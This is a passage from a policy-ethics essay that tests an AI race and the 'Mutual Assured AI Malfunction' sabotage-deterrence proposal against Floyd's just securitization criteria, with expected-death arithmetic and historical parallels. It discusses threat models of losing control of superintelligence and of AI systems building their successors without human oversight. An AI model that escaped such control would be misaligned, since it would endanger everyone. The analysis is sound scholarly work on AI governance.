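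This reply makes a just cause possible, but Aschenbrenner does not provide the evidence to establish one. He admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions and says Americans should assume that China will make an all-out effort. An assumption can justify preparing for a danger, such as by protecting AI labs from spies, but Floyd requires decisive evidence for emergency measures.

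A government can also describe the danger in more than one way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that national and humanity-wide securitization can operate together, although competition between states often undermines cooperation. The United States could protect its labs and still offer China limits that would apply to both countries.

### Whose survival counts

Under Floyd's rule that only democratic states are just referents, the United States could justly use emergency measures to save its political system from a Chinese superintelligence, but China could not do so to save Communist Party rule from an American one. The Chinese people still count as just referents, however, so their government may protect them from conquest or from an AI that might kill everyone. The two governments therefore have equal standing to act against a loss of control over AI, the danger that threatens all of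 humanity.

Floyd also requires a just political order to respect the needs of outsiders. A democracy that knowingly exposed the rest of the world to a large risk of extinction in order to stay ahead in the AI race would have trouble meeting this condition.

Naming humanity as the referent object removes the advantage for democracies and changes the proportionality calculation. Suppose an American race would cut the chance that China permanently dominates the world from 20 percent to 5 percent, but raise the chance that AI kills everyone from 5 percent to 10 percent. The added risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

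If the government says it is protecting Americans, it may count only the benefit to them. Even if domination were as bad as death for all 340 million Americans, reducing the risk by 15 points would be equivalent to saving only 51 million lives, and the race would be disproportionate. If the government says it is protecting humanity, it may count the benefit to all 8 billion people. The race would then be proportionate if domination were at least a third as bad as extinction, a judgment many people would accept. A government therefore has a strong incentive to say it is acting for humanity, whether or not it is sincere.

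### Whether racing reduces the danger

Aschenbrenner would dispute the assumption that racing makes extinction more likely, since he thinks a long lead would give the United States time to be careful. But Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, so the six-month safety delay Aschenbrenner describes would use up the entire lead. He hopes better security would lengthen the lead by preventing China from stealing American methods.

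*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding them would slow the American effort and send talent abroad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect China to see a huge government project from space and to respond before it succeeded. China might attack the project, or rush its own and take less care.

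Fear of losing can also change how much risk officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that the chance of igniting the atmosphere must be no more than three in a million. With today's population, that would mean 24,000 expected deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more, which would mean at least 800 million expected deaths.

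On present evidence, a race to superintelligence fails the proportionality test. A lead of several years would strengthen the case for racing, as would strong evidence that China was about to build superintelligence and use it for conquest. Even then, racing would have to work better than less harmful options, such as export controls, secure labs and a treaty with inspections.

Aschenbrenner objects to AI treaties because a few months of secret work might be decisive. He says the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. His objection is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it is weaker against a treaty whose inspectors could find large training runs early, though they would have less time the faster AI improves.

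### Comparing words with deeds

An AI race would be agent-benefiting securitization if it mainly served the government running it. In Floyd's example of the Clinton administration's environmental policy, what officials funded did not match what they said they were protecting. Observers could look for a similar mismatch in an AI race by comparing a government's claim to be protecting humanity with what it does at a few revealing moments.

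| Situation | Conduct that fits protecting humanity | Conduct that fits protecting a lead |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own AI fails a serious safety test | It stops and warns its rivals about the problem | It continues and hides the result |
| A rival offers limits that inspectors could check | It negotiates and accepts inspections of its own sites | It refuses, or demands limits only for the rival |
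| The rival falls far behind or gives up | It slows down | It finds a new reason to hurry |
| It succeeds in building superintelligence | It accepts outside supervision and shares medical advances | It uses the system to win trade disputes or weaken its domestic opponents |

The Manhattan Project shows that a project can continue after the rival that justified it has dropped out. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for moral reasons. The United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The war against Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so continuing does not prove bad faith.

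Keeping dangerous research secret or refusing an unverifiable treaty is weak evidence that a government is insincere, because a sincere government would also do the first and might reasonably do the second. The evidence is much stronger when a government could make everyone safer with little sacrifice but declines because it would lose some of its advantage. Much of this evidence would come too late to prevent a disaster. Legislators could get some of it earlier by requiring the government to state, before the project began, which test results would make it stop, and by letting independent experts see those results.

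A government that openly said it was protecting American democracy could seek a lead in AI without being insincere. It would then have to justify this under the stricter calculation, which counts only benefits to Americans.

The same scrutiny should apply to people who call for a race. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts. That is a reason to check his assumptions carefully, though it does not make them false. He also expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on a project in which AI companies would have a large financial interest.

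### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI data company Scale AI) expect states in an AI race to sabotage rival projects, and they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They argue that one state's attempt to build superintelligence endangers every other state, because it might lose control of the system and everyone might die, or it could keep control and dominate the others.

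Other states would therefore try to disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical strikes. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and says the major powers are already in it.

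The policy analyst Peter Wildeford argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, partly because governments can see each other's missiles much more clearly than each other's AI progress. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in an essay arguing that deterrence is still the best option.

The two kinds of deterrence also differ morally. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate against a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, in peacetime. McMahan's objection to preventive war applies here too, though it has less force against a cyberattack that damages only computers.

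A state would have just cause for sabotage if it had decisive evidence that a particular government was about to let AI systems develop their own successors at full speed without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about such a project and think people would probably lose control of it. But they also say a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project is too dangerous, and belief alone does not satisfy Floyd's test. As Rataj argues, a rival's intentions are hard to judge, and companies already use AI to help develop new models. Outsiders may struggle to tell when ordinary research has become the kind that would justify sabotage.

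A government's intentions are easier to check when it sabotages a rival's project than when it joins a race. A government that disables a rival's project should also stop any equally dangerous project of its own. If it doesn't, it is protecting its lead.

Several of the paper's proposals fit Floyd's necessity test. The paper calls on countries to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. It also calls for inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs everyday AI services.

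Covert sabotage would probably kill fewer people than a missile, but it cannot deter a government that never learns of it. Sabotage that disrupts an AI system's training without stopping it could also leave a dangerous system that is harder to predict. And a government that never admits to a sabotage campaign cannot publicly announce its end, as Floyd's termination test ideally requires.

### The risk of nuclear war

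Sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it, so its benefit depends on what governments do with the extra time. Suppose one act of sabotage has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, which amounts to 10 million expected deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. A reduction of that size could be realistic if the evidence against the project was strong and negotiators were ready to use the time.

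Repeated sabotage is much harder to justify. If two countries carried out 20 such acts over several years, the chance of war would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20), which implies roughly 180 million expected deaths. To be proportionate, the acts together would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than two percentage points. The risk of war might also rise with each act, because a government that had suffered several attacks could mistake the next one for the start of a war. On these assumptions, a single act against a clearly dangerous project might be proportionate, but a long exchange of sabotage probably would not be.

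History gives some reason for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war. Superintelligence could be a worse threat, especially if it let one side disarm the other, but the United States turned out to be able to live with a danger it had considered attacking to prevent.

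The standoff is not meant to last for decades. Under the proposal, governments that want the benefits of better AI are expected to accept inspections in exchange for protection from sabotage. The proposal rejects a voluntary pause because nobody could verify it, but it would also need reliable verification to end the standoff. Threatening sabotage is therefore easiest to defend as a way to get inspections that apply to both sides. A government that refused to let inspectors into its own data centers could not claim that sabotage was its last resort.
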